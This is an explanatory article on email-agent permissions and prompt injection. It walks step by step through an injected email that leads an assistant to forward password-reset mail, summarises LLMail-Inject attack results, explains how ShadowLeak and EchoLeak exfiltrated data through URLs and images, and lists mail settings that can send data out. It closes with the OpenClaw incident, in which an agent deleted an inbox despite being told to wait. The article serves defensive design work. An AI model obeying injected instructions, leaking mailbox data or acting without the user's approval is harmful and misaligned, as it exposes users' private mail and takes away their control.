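These features are useful, but a reminder to six attendees needs none of them. They require the user to let the app read, change and delete everything in the mailbox. Nylas chose to require this access, although Microsoft's permissions would allow something much narrower. When an app asks for more access than its task seems to need, it is worth finding out whether the mail provider or a company in between requires it.

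### Access to one mailbox or to all of them

Microsoft offers most mail permissions in two versions. A delegated permission lets an app act on behalf of a signed-in user. An application permission lets an app act without a signed-in user and, unless somebody restricts it, reach every mailbox in the organisation. The application version of Mail.Send is titled "Send mail as any user".

Microsoft requires an administrator's consent for the application versions, but not for the delegated versions of the four mail permissions in the table. An employee can therefore often connect an agent with delegated permissions without an administrator's approval, although some organisations have stricter rules.

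An agent can work overnight without an application permission. If its app also requests the offline_access scope, it gets a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens after the old ones expire. The app can then keep working for a single user, which is far better for a personal assistant than having access to everybody's mail.

Application permissions make more sense for an agent that doesn't work for any particular employee, such as a customer support agent that answers mail sent to a shared address. If a company with 500 mailboxes gives such an agent the application version of Mail.ReadWrite so that it can draft answers for staff to check, the agent can't send mail, but it can read and delete mail in all 500 mailboxes. If the company adds Mail.Send, the agent can also send mail to customers from any of those mailboxes, including the finance director's.

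Administrators can prevent this with an application access policy, which limits an app to specific mailboxes when its permission would otherwise cover all of them. Microsoft offers these policies for the application versions of Mail.Read, Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send. If the policy names only the support mailbox, the agent in the example can't access the other 499. The policy doesn't restrict recipients, so an agent with Mail.Send could still send an answer to the wrong customer.

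Delegated access can also extend beyond the user's own mail. Mail.ReadWrite.Shared covers any mailbox that other people have shared with the user, and Mail.Send.Shared lets an app send on other people's behalf. If someone who manages a director's email grants these permissions to an agent meant for their own inbox, the agent also gets access to the director's. Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send are better choices unless the task involves shared mail.

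Google's similar arrangement for organisations is called domain-wide delegation. An administrator authorises a service account, which belongs to an application rather than a person, to act as users across the organisation. The administrator's settings determine what the application can do, and users don't see a consent screen. The difference between gmail.compose and gmail.send matters even more here, because one badly chosen scope could let an agent send email as any employee.

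### Gmail's new scopes for drafts

By December 2026, Google's *MCP Tools Reference* listed two additional scopes for the create_draft tool, gmail.drafts and gmail.drafts.create. For list_drafts, which shows existing drafts, it listed gmail.drafts and a third new scope, gmail.drafts.readonly.

Google seems to have introduced the new scopes that autumn. They were absent from its public scope list in June, and the September documentation for create_draft listed only the three older scopes. By 23 September, Google had not announced the new scopes in its release notes for Workspace, its office software suite.

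It isn't clear whether ordinary developers can request these scopes yet. As of late November, Google's setup guide for the Gmail server still listed gmail.readonly, gmail.compose and gmail.modify as the scopes to add, plus a settings scope for agents that create filters. A drafting agent set up this way gets two scopes that allow sending. Developers can enter scopes by hand on the setup page, so they could try adding gmail.drafts, but Google may not accept it.

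Google also doesn't state whether the new scopes exclude sending. Their names and the way Google has divided them suggest that they do. A token with only gmail.drafts.create can create drafts but not list existing ones, and the reverse is true of a token with only gmail.drafts.readonly. Separating permissions this finely would make little sense if the broader gmail.drafts scope also allowed sending. Google's documentation for drafts.send didn't list any of the new scopes in August, but this is weak evidence because they may not have existed then.

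A developer who can get a token with one of these scopes could check in a few minutes whether it allows sending. They would create a draft addressed to themselves, try to send it with drafts.send, and then try to send a new message with the ordinary sending function. The token should have no other Gmail scopes, since gmail.compose or gmail.modify would also allow sending.

If the new scopes exclude sending, gmail.readonly plus gmail.drafts.create would suit the reply-drafting task better than anything Microsoft offers. The agent could read mail and add drafts but not send, and it probably couldn't change or delete existing mail. Until a developer has confirmed that the new scopes exclude sending, it is safest to assume that any Gmail token that can create drafts can also send them.

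## The mailbox assistant that an incoming email can trick into sending

Giving an email agent send permission it doesn't need is mainly a risk when people other than the user can influence the agent, and anyone who knows the mailbox's address can try. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in its list of the main security risks for applications built on language models, describes a developer who builds a personal assistant to summarise incoming mail. The assistant only needs to read mail, but the developer connects it through an extension (OWASP's word for a plugin or set of tools) that can also send it. A malicious email then tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker.

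### How the attack works

OWASP describes the attack in a sentence. In a typical assistant, it would go roughly like this:

1. The attacker emails the user. The message looks like a delivery notice, but a paragraph near the end tells the assistant to find password reset emails and forward them to an outside address.
2. The next morning, the user asks for a summary of new mail. The host application fetches the messages and gives them to the model along with the user's request.
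3. The model treats the attacker's paragraph as part of its task and writes a call to search for "password reset". The host runs the search and returns the results.
4. The model writes a call to send_message with the attacker's address and the text it found. The host attaches the user's token, and the mail service delivers the message because the token covers sending.
5. The model writes the summary. Unless the user looks in the sent folder, they may never find out.

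The attacker doesn't need a password, and the user doesn't have to click on anything. Every component except the model works correctly. This is the confused deputy problem again, with the assistant in the place of Hardy's compiler.

OWASP's definition of excessive agency covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whatever the cause. It includes a model forwarding someone's mail because of a hallucination, with no attacker involved. The remedies therefore limit what the model can do and don't depend on detecting an attack.

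### OWASP's three remedies

OWASP suggests an extension that only reads mail, a read-only scope, and a rule that the user must review each message and press Send. A developer can use any of these alone or combine them.

With a read-only extension, the attack fails at step 4 because the host has no sending function to run. Like any limit on the tool list, this protection is incomplete if the token permits sending or another tool can send mail. OWASP advises against open-ended tools, such as one that runs any shell command, partly because nobody can list everything they allow.

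With a read-only scope, such as gmail.readonly or Microsoft's Mail.Read, the mail service rejects the request in step 4 even if the extension has a sending function. The scope doesn't stop steps 1 to 3, so the model still collects the password reset emails, which could reach the attacker by some route other than email. A read-only scope is enough for the morning summaries, but it also prevents the assistant from drafting replies.

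An assistant that writes replies needs the third remedy, a person who presses Send. This would work well in OWASP's example, because if an assistant that normally writes summaries drafted an email full of password reset links to an unknown address, nearly anyone would delete it.

The user's review is less reliable when they expect a draft. Suppose the attacker emails an ordinary question about an invoice, with a hidden instruction to include details from other emails in the reply. The draft is addressed to the person who asked, as the user expects, and only the fourth paragraph contains the leaked details. A user who checks the address and skims the opening might well send it. Gmail's older drafting scopes also allow sending, so they can't make the agent wait for the user.

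The summarising assistant's task never involved sending, so the read-only extension and the read-only scope don't stop it from doing its job, and leaving either out would be hard to justify.

None of the three remedies stops an attacker from fooling the model. A malicious email could still make the assistant write a summary that tells the user to call a false number for their bank, and the user, who has the authority the assistant lacks, might act on it.

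OWASP also suggests limiting how fast the assistant can send, which reduces damage without preventing the attack. A limit of five messages an hour would greatly slow an attacker who wanted to send phishing emails to all the user's contacts, but stealing a password reset link takes only one message.

Excessive agency rose from sixth in OWASP's 2025 list to third in the 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) published in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is first and sensitive information disclosure second, so the mailbox example involves all of the top three risks. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says this edition was the first to weigh experts' rankings against a large body of real incidents, and that the two matched most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity has a commercial interest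 in the subject because it sells protection for agents. The ranking also doesn't show how often these attacks happen.

### The LLMail-Inject challenge

Microsoft researchers and others ran a public contest to see how easily people could trick an email assistant into sending an email. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest and its results.

Entrants played the attacker. They wrote the subject and body of an email, which went into a simulated mailbox. A simulated user then made a fixed request, and the assistant read the attacker's email along with others. The assistant could call a send_email tool without asking anyone. To succeed, an entrant had to get past the defence and make the assistant send a particular text to a particular address. There were four levels:

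- Level 1: the user asked for a summary of the two latest emails, and the attacker's came second.
- Level 2: the user asked for a summary of the ten latest, with the attacker's in the middle.
- Level 3: the user asked about a project, and the attacker's email had to be among the ten most relevant that the assistant's search found.
- Level 4: the user asked about a budget, and the assistant had to send the attacker a profit forecast from another email.

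Level 4 is very close to OWASP's example.

The organisers used two fairly small models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and five defences. Prompt Shield is a Microsoft classifier that looks for attacks in the text. Spotlighting marks the text of the emails, for instance by replacing the spaces with an unusual string, and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text. TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails to detect whether its task has changed. The "LLM judge" is a language model prompted to flag injections. The fifth defence combined the other four. The four levels, two models and five defences made 40 versions of the problem.

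All of these defences were meant to detect the attack or make the model ignore it, and the assistant always kept its sending tool. The contest therefore measured how well a developer can protect an assistant that can still send email.

Entrants had some advantages over a real attacker. They knew which defence they faced, learned which stages each attempt had passed, and could fail as often as they liked, but they couldn't see the assistant's output or the exact name of the tool. A real attacker could make up for much of their disadvantage by setting up the same assistant on their own mailbox and practising there.

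The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025, with 621 participants and 370,724 submissions. A second phase in March and April 2025, with stronger defences, added 218 participants and 90,916 submissions. In total, 839 people made 461,640 submissions.

### How far the attacks got

Abdelnabi and colleagues recorded what the model did even when a defence had flagged the email. These are the approximate figures for the main phase:

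| Stage | No defence flagged the email | A defence flagged the email |
|---|---|---|
| The model received the email | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| It called the sending tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| It used the right address | 6,100 | 28,600 |
| It also used the right text | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 submissions in the bottom left, less than 1% of the total, counted as successes. This understates the danger to a user in one respect, because it excludes another 4,200 cases in which the assistant sent an email that nobody had asked for and no defence detected. Those entries failed because the address or text was wrong.

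The defences flagged 88% of the 24,400 submissions that produced exactly the email the attacker wanted. The model called the tool for 19% of flagged emails but only 4% of unflagged ones, so wording that was better at getting the model to call the tool tended to be easier to detect.

Some successful attacks looked like normal office mail. In one, "Nate" asks whether the reader remembered to send a confirmation to a contact, complains that the boss is yelling, and offers pizza and beer as thanks. Colleagues often write emails like this, so such attacks are very hard for a text classifier to detect.

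The next table compares the defences. The first column of figures is for level 4 with GPT-4o-mini. The second averages over all levels and counts only teams that eventually succeeded. For the third, Abdelnabi and colleagues went back after the contest and reran the detectors on main-phase attacks that had triggered the sending tool.

| Defence | Teams that beat it | Attempts before first success | Attacks detected in the rerun |
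|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60% | 89 | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not given | does not detect |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All combined | 17% | not given | 99.8% |

The LLM judge detected 99.4% of attacks, but about a third of the teams that tried to beat it at level 4 succeeded because they kept trying. The number of attempts varied enormously between teams, so 506 attempts is only a rough guide to the effort required.

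Detection also wrongly flags ordinary mail. Of 1,000 real emails from Enron, the energy company whose mail became a public research dataset, the judge flagged 5% and the full combination 10%. At the higher rate, someone who receives 60 emails a day would have about six legitimate ones flagged, and an assistant that left them out of the summary would be much less useful. Removing the sending tool doesn't affect which emails the assistant can read.

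In the second phase, no submission beat the full combination of defences with GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had made several changes at once, including revising the classifier and the judge's prompt and adding a blocklist of earlier attacks, so it isn't clear which change mattered most.

### Results for newer models

Abdelnabi and colleagues later tried attacks from the contest on models that weren't in it. The attacks made GPT-4o call the sending tool 58% of the time, GPT-5 mini 47%, and GPT-5 about 23%. They worked 32% of the time on Meta SecAlign, which was specially trained to resist prompt injection. On earlier tests, SecAlign had failed less than 5% of the time, and GPT-5 had failed at most 0.2% of the time on tests with agents. Those tests used a few fixed templates, and people writing their own attacks found weaknesses that the templates missed.

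The researchers also had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attack emails based on techniques from the contest. Of these, 90 (18%) worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) against GPT-5.2. Nobody revised the emails that failed, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, its July model, contains some of the best recent results against prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios with browser agents. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for Anthropic's September model, reports that resistance improved again.

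This is real progress, but even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all browser attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers also look for attacks the test left out.

A model's resistance to prompt injection in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. Developers of email assistants should therefore look for tests on email.

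### What a low success rate means over many attempts

The earlier calculation for repeated attacks generalises to 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and *n* is the number of independent attempts. Gray Swan's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, provide a check on this formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the measured rates:

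| Attempts | Formula with *p* = 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula is roughly right for ten attempts but gives far too high a success rate for 100. Attempts aren't independent, presumably because some situations are much harder to attack than others, and an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard one. Still, the success rate rose from under 5% for one attempt to 63% for 100.

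An attacker who doesn't care whose mail they steal can also spread the attempts over many people. Suppose 10,000 people use an assistant as resistant as Opus 5 was in Gray Swan's test, and an attacker sends each of them 15 emails. At a success rate of 2.0% per person, the attacker would succeed against about 200 of them. This estimate doesn't assume that the attacks succeed or fail independently of each other. The attacker would have to send 150,000 emails, which is not many for a spammer. Spam filters would stop some of them, so the number of victims could be much lower.

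If those 200 assistants can send mail, the attacker could steal mail from 200 inboxes, but if they can only draft, the attack produces 200 strange drafts that most of the users would probably notice. The model is just as easy to fool when it can only draft, but the attacker gains much less.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", has a rule for deciding which combinations of tools are dangerous. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all of these:

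- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, find the data and send it away. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails.

A mailbox supplies the first two parts of the trifecta, since it holds private messages and anyone can add to it. An assistant that reads mail completes the trifecta if it can also send data out, and permission to send email is the obvious way to do that. Removing that permission breaks the combination only if the agent has no other outbound channel. This is hard to ensure because, according to Willison, the possible channels are almost limitless.

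In Willison's example, an email asks "Simon's assistant" to forward his password reset emails and then delete them from the inbox. An agent with only Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite permission could still delete them. The trifecta rule is about theft, so it doesn't cover this sort of damage.

By June 2025, Willison had listed 17 cases in which researchers found such attacks against real products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data got out. They evidently found this easier than making the model ignore the instructions. Willison is suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is "very much a failing grade" in web security. People who combine tools from different companies can't count on any of them to block the route, so Willison advises avoiding the combination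 altogether.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

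If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or the developer should use another reliable way to check what it does. A session here means work within one context window, so an agent that restarts with a fresh context begins a new session.

Property [C] is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes changes such as deleting mail. Saving a draft technically changes state too, but Meta's example allows an agent with [A] and [B] to write emails if a person checks each draft before it goes out, so a drafting assistant can follow the rule.

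Meta applies the rule to "Email-Bot", an imaginary assistant that reads a spam email and obeys an instruction to forward the user's inbox. There are three ways to fix it:

| Properties kept | Change to Email-Bot | How well it suits a personal mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| [B] and [C] | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Poorly, since much useful mail comes from strangers |
| [A] and [C] | It has no access to private data | Hardly at all, since the mail is private |
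| [A] and [B] | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | Well, if the user has time to check |

Trusting known senders is also risky. Melissa and ILOVEYOU spread through mail from people the victims knew, and a friend can forward a malicious message without noticing anything wrong. For most personal mailboxes, limiting what the agent sends is the only one of these fixes that keeps the assistant useful.

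The rule also supports separating the tasks from the earlier example. An agent that summarises mail with a read-only token has [A] and [B]. An agent that sends reminders with fixed text, and takes only the time and attendees from the calendar, has [C] and a little of [B]. One agent that does both in a single session has all three. Separating the tasks works only if untrusted text doesn't pass between the two sessions. If the summarising agent saves notes and the reminder agent reads them, an attacker's instruction could reach the reminder agent through the notes.

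### Objections to the two rules

Many of the jobs people want agents to do need all three properties. Bowley, in *Does the "lethal trifecta" kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, thinks people don't yet appreciate how much this restricts agents. An agent that answers suppliers' questions overnight has to read strangers' mail, look up orders and reply. Meta concedes that background work fits the rule badly, because stopping for a person can be disruptive or ineffective. An overnight agent could leave its replies as drafts until morning, which is fine for most correspondence. But a service that promises an answer in ten minutes needs send permission, with tighter limits on what it can send and to whom.

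Evoke Security (2025), a company that works on securing agents, objects that human approval "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". Meta also warns that a user may confirm blindly. This is a good reason not to rely on approval for tasks that don't require sending email. A summarising assistant with a read-only token can't send, so it never has to ask for approval. Reading a draft reply before sending it is less of a burden than answering a warning about something unexpected, because the user would otherwise have had to write the reply.

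The rules may also become too strict as models improve. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). If attacks eventually succeed so rarely that the expected loss doesn't justify the effort of checking every message, it will make sense to let agents send more freely. A success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts seems too high for a mailbox that receives password resets and bank statements, but it might be acceptable for a shared address that receives only questions about opening hours. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, so developers shouldn't plan on the rate reaching zero.

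An agent can follow both rules and still do harm without an attacker. Meta states that the Rule of Two doesn't protect against agents' own mistakes, and recommends using it alongside least privilege. An agent that reads only trusted mail has just [B] and [C], but it could still send a salary list to the wrong person.

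## How mailbox data gets out when the agent cannot send email

An agent that can't send email can still leak a user's mail through another outbound channel, meaning any route by which information can leave the user's control. Researchers demonstrated this in 2025 with ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT, and EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In both cases, an attacker emailed the user, and the assistant sent private data to the attacker through a web request. OpenAI and Microsoft have fixed the flaws. Willison counted EchoLeak as another case of the lethal trifecta.

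### How a web request carries data

When a browser or agent opens a web page, it sends the page's full address to the site, and sites commonly log these addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can exploit this by getting an agent to request an address on the attacker's site with private information, such as a document title, added to the end. The attacker then reads the information in the site's log. The page can be blank, and the user may never notice the request.

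Loading an image also sends a request, and many apps load images automatically. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes a leak of this kind that its author reported to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft fixed it in Bing Chat that May by generally blocking images. By the author's account, OpenAI had little interest in fixing it at the time.

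Ordinary links can leak data too. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that chat apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch previews of links in messages. If a malicious email makes an agent put private data in a link and send it to its user in one of these apps, fetching the preview can send the data out before anyone clicks. The attack only requires the agent to reply to its own user, which almost every agent must be able to do.

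### ShadowLeak in ChatGPT's Deep Research

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that reads sources and writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and let it browse the web in the same session. *ShadowLeak*, the security company Radware's account of a flaw it found in Deep Research, describes a user who asks for research on the day's emails about a new employee. The mailbox contains a genuine message with the employee's name and address, and a message from an attacker with instructions the user can't see, perhaps in white text on a white background. The agent reads both messages and, as instructed, opens a URL on the attacker's site that contains the employee's details.

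The user only asked for a report, and nothing on the screen revealed the leak. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own network and computers couldn't have seen it either.

Radware's early emails failed because the model identified them as malicious, and later versions worked only some of the time. Radware kept revising the email until the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests. However persuasive the email was, this attack would have failed if the agent had been unable to open a page of the attacker's choosing.

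Loading an image and opening a web page can both send data to an outside site. According to Radware, ChatGPT already restricted the sites from which it would load images, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the pages Deep Research could open.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it as resolved on 3 September. According to Creative Collaboration's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* (2026), the fix restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as provided, with nothing added. Radware soon got around this with a variant it named ZombieAgent. Radware reported the variant to OpenAI in September, and OpenAI fixed the problem in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. A rule against altering addresses can't fully close the channel, because an agent's choice of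 which address to open can convey information.

In January 2026, OpenAI described a stricter check. A crawler with no access to users' data builds an index of addresses on the public web, and an agent can open an address automatically only if it is in that index. For any other address, the agent has to try a different site or the user has to approve a warning. An address containing a password reset code from the user's mailbox won't be in the index. OpenAI chose this over a list of trusted sites because a trusted site can redirect a request elsewhere, and because people who see frequent false alarms learn to click through warnings. The same mechanism covers searches and page visits in Deep Research, according to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*.

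OpenAI says the check is meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking data through a web address, but that it doesn't make the pages trustworthy. A user can still approve a bad request.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an organisation's emails, documents and other work data. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes how an outsider could exploit it by sending an email. When Copilot retrieved the email while answering a question, instructions in the email made it put private data in an image address in its answer. Outlook or Teams then loaded the image without the user clicking on anything.

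The attack got past three defenses Microsoft already had: a classifier to detect prompt injection, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of sites the app could load content from. The list failed because an approved Microsoft service would fetch an outside address on the app's behalf, a weakness similar to the redirects that worried OpenAI.

Aim Labs, the research group that found the flaw, told Microsoft about it in January 2025. Microsoft finalised the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own hosted service, so customers had nothing to install. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National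 Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

| | ShadowLeak | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant could read | The user's Gmail, and the web | Work data in Microsoft 365, including email |
| Outbound channel | A web page the agent opened | An image in the assistant's answer |
| What the user had to do | Ask for a report on their mail | Use Copilot normally |
| Report to the company | 18 June 2025 | January 2025 |
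| Fix | Early August 2025 | May 2025 |

Taking away send permission would not have prevented either leak, because neither assistant used email to get the data out.

### Permissions that cause email to go out

Some permissions let an app cause email to leave the account even though their names don't mention sending. The table shows four examples from Microsoft's documentation, none of which requires Mail.Send.

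| Feature | Permission | Who receives the email | What it can contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding rule | MailboxSettings.ReadWrite | Any address in the rule, unless the organisation blocks it | Incoming messages that match the rule |
| Automatic reply | MailboxSettings.ReadWrite | People who write to the user | Any text the app supplies |
| Calendar invitation | Calendars.ReadWrite | Up to 500 attendees | A subject and free text |
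| File-sharing notice | Files.ReadWrite | Anyone the app names | Access to a file, and up to 2,000 characters of text |

Microsoft's description of the MailboxSettings.ReadWrite permission includes the sentence "Does not include permission to send mail." An app with only this permission can't call the functions that send a message, but it can create an inbox rule that makes Outlook forward messages. The app chooses which messages Outlook forwards and where they go. The example in Microsoft's instructions for creating a rule forwards a person's messages to another address.

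The permission doesn't include reading mail either, but an app could get around that limit too by creating a rule that forwards copies of all future mail to a mailbox its developer controls. Outlook carries out the rule, so it would keep working after the user disconnected the app. According to Microsoft's *messageRuleActions resource type*, a rule can also permanently delete incoming messages, so the user might never see a warning about the forwarding.

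Microsoft 365 now blocks automatic forwarding to outside addresses by default, although administrators can allow it. The block applies only to external forwarding, so a misled agent could still forward the finance director's mail to a colleague who shouldn't see it.

An app that sets automatic replies has less control over who receives them, but complete control over the text. Microsoft's *Update user mailbox settings* shows separate messages for colleagues and outsiders, with the second going to every outsider who writes. An attacker who got an agent to put private information in that message could collect it by emailing the user. An agent could also reveal private information without an attacker, for instance by reading about a hospital appointment and mentioning it in the out-of-office message that customers receive.

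In *Proposal for Enhanced Permission Granularity in Microsoft Graph API*, a developer posting as guttaeab (2024) asked Microsoft for a separate permission for automatic replies, since an app that only manages those has to request access to other settings too. Such a permission would at least prevent an agent that only needs to set an out-of-office message from creating forwarding rules. The description of MailboxSettings.ReadWrite would be more helpful if it included a warning that rules and automatic replies can send mail.

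Google divides Gmail's settings between two scopes. An ordinary app can request gmail.settings.basic, which covers filters and general settings. Only administrators' service accounts can use gmail.settings.sharing, which covers sensitive settings such as who can manage the user's mail. This division is safer than Microsoft's, but anyone giving an agent the basic scope should still check what the filters and other settings it covers can cause Gmail to send.

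Permission to create calendar events can amount to permission to send email. When an app creates an event with attendees, Microsoft's server emails an invitation to all of them. The example in the documentation has the subject "Let's go for lunch" and the text "Does noon work for you?", which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary email. In *Ability to update or create an event without sending a notification email*, a discussion on Microsoft's community site, developers ask for a way to turn these emails off, and one points out that Google already offers this. The meeting-reminder agent from the earlier example only needs to read the calendar, so it shouldn't have permission to create events.

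A file-sharing notice can do more damage than a calendar invitation because the recipient also gets access to the file and may be able to edit it. An app can also use Microsoft's sharing function to grant access without emailing anyone, so monitoring outgoing mail would miss the leak.

### What a draft can carry

A draft can leak data before anybody sends it. A misled agent could add an image from an outside site and put private information in the image's address, as Copilot did in EchoLeak. When the user opens the draft to check it for leaks, their mail program may request the image and thereby send the information to that site.

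Google's create_draft tool guards against this by removing any images from the formatted text that aren't attached to the draft. The protection is part of this tool, so developers who create drafts another way should test whether it applies there too. A simple alternative is to limit the agent to plain text. Neither measure removes links, so private data in a link's address could still leak if the user or the recipient clicked on it.

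Google labels create_draft as a tool that doesn't interact with outside entities. A host application may use labels like this to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. The label is reasonable for saving a draft, but the draft's text may have come from a stranger and may soon be sent to another. A host that skips confirmation when the agent saves a draft should still have the user review the draft before it is sent.

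Other problems cause harm only when the user presses Send:

- **A changed account number.** Suppose the user asks the agent to send a customer the company's bank details, and a malicious email has supplied a different account number. The recipient, tone and amount are all correct, so the user would have to compare the digits with a reliable record to notice. The customer then pays the attacker on the user's instructions.
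- **An extra blind-copy recipient.** Google's tool lets an agent fill in the Bcc field. Other recipients can't see that address, and the user may overlook it if the compose screen doesn't display it prominently. Everything in the message then goes to the attacker along with the intended recipient.

A person reading a draft for tone and general sense will often miss an added recipient or changed bank details. Software can help by displaying every recipient, highlighting any who weren't in the original conversation, and inserting bank details from a record the agent can't change. These measures also help prevent innocent mistakes, such as an agent copying an old account number from last year's invoice.

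If several employees share a support mailbox, they may all be able to read the drafts an agent saves there. An agent with access to a manager's inbox could copy a salary or a medical detail into one of those drafts, and colleagues could see it before the manager deletes it. The agent should therefore save drafts in a mailbox whose readers already have access to the information it used.

Microsoft has announced that apps will need elevated permission to change sensitive properties of messages that aren't drafts. Drafts are exempt, so an agent could still change one after the user has checked it.

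### Listing an agent's outbound channels

A tool can leak mailbox data if the agent's use of it could change anything that another person can observe. This includes web requests, shared files and invitations, which are easy to miss in a search for tools with "send" in their names. Even an agent's choice between two fixed web addresses can leak information, because the owner of the sites could see which one it opened.

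To apply the test, a user or developer can work through these steps:

1. List the agent's tools, the scopes on its token, and every app that displays its output. Include scopes that no current tool uses, since someone who steals the token could use them.
2. For each item, work out what another person could observe if the agent misused it. Include settings that keep working after the agent stops.
3. Note who chooses the destination, and whether a person sees the contents before they leave.
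4. Remove whatever the task doesn't need. For the remaining channels, fix the destination or require approval.

Suppose an assistant on Microsoft 365 drafts replies for the user. Its token has Mail.ReadWrite, MailboxSettings.ReadWrite, Calendars.ReadWrite and Files.ReadWrite, but not Mail.Send. It also has a tool that opens web pages, and it talks to the user through a chat app. The list would look something like this:

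| Permission or feature | How data could get out | Who chooses the destination | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail.ReadWrite | The user sends a bad draft, or other people read a draft in a shared mailbox | The agent, unless the user corrects it | Keep; use plain text, show all recipients and save only to a private mailbox |
| MailboxSettings.ReadWrite | Forwarding rules | The agent | Remove |
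| MailboxSettings.ReadWrite | Automatic replies | Anyone who writes to the user | Remove |
| Calendars.ReadWrite | Invitations | The agent | Replace with read-only access if replies depend on the user's free time |
| Files.ReadWrite | Sharing a file, or writing private data into a file others can open | The agent, or whoever shared the file earlier | Remove, or allow only reading |
| Web page tool | The address of a page | The agent | Remove, or allow only addresses already known to be public |
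| Chat app | Images and link previews in the agent's answers | The agent | Turn off automatic loading and previews |

The assistant can't send email, but it has at least ten ways to get data out, counting the two under Mail.ReadWrite, the two under Files.ReadWrite and the two in the chat app separately. Most of them come from permissions it doesn't need, since drafting replies requires only reading mail and writing drafts. After the changes, data can get out mainly through a draft that the user chooses to send. If the user keeps the web tool, its requests also need attention, because the agent would still be reading strangers' mail and contacting outside sites in the same session.

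The result is worth testing on an account with no real data. The tester can put an invented name in the mailbox and try to get it to an outside address or website by each route in the table. They should call the tools directly as well as asking the agent, because a refusal may only mean that the model recognised a suspicious request, as Deep Research did with Radware's early emails. If the direct call also fails, the block doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

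## Assistants that acted without the user's go-ahead

Agents sometimes delete or send things without the user's approval even when no attacker has emailed them instructions. This happens because they lose the user's instruction or go beyond it. The best-documented case of 2026 involved deleting mail, but the same failure could happen with sending.

### The OpenClaw inbox incident

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through a chat app. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting.

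Most of the details come from Yue's posts and a screenshot, which Willison (2026) reproduces and describes. Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox and "suggest what you would archive or delete", adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old mail from some of her other accounts, and this inbox held her personal email. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the workflow had succeeded for weeks on what she called a toy inbox.

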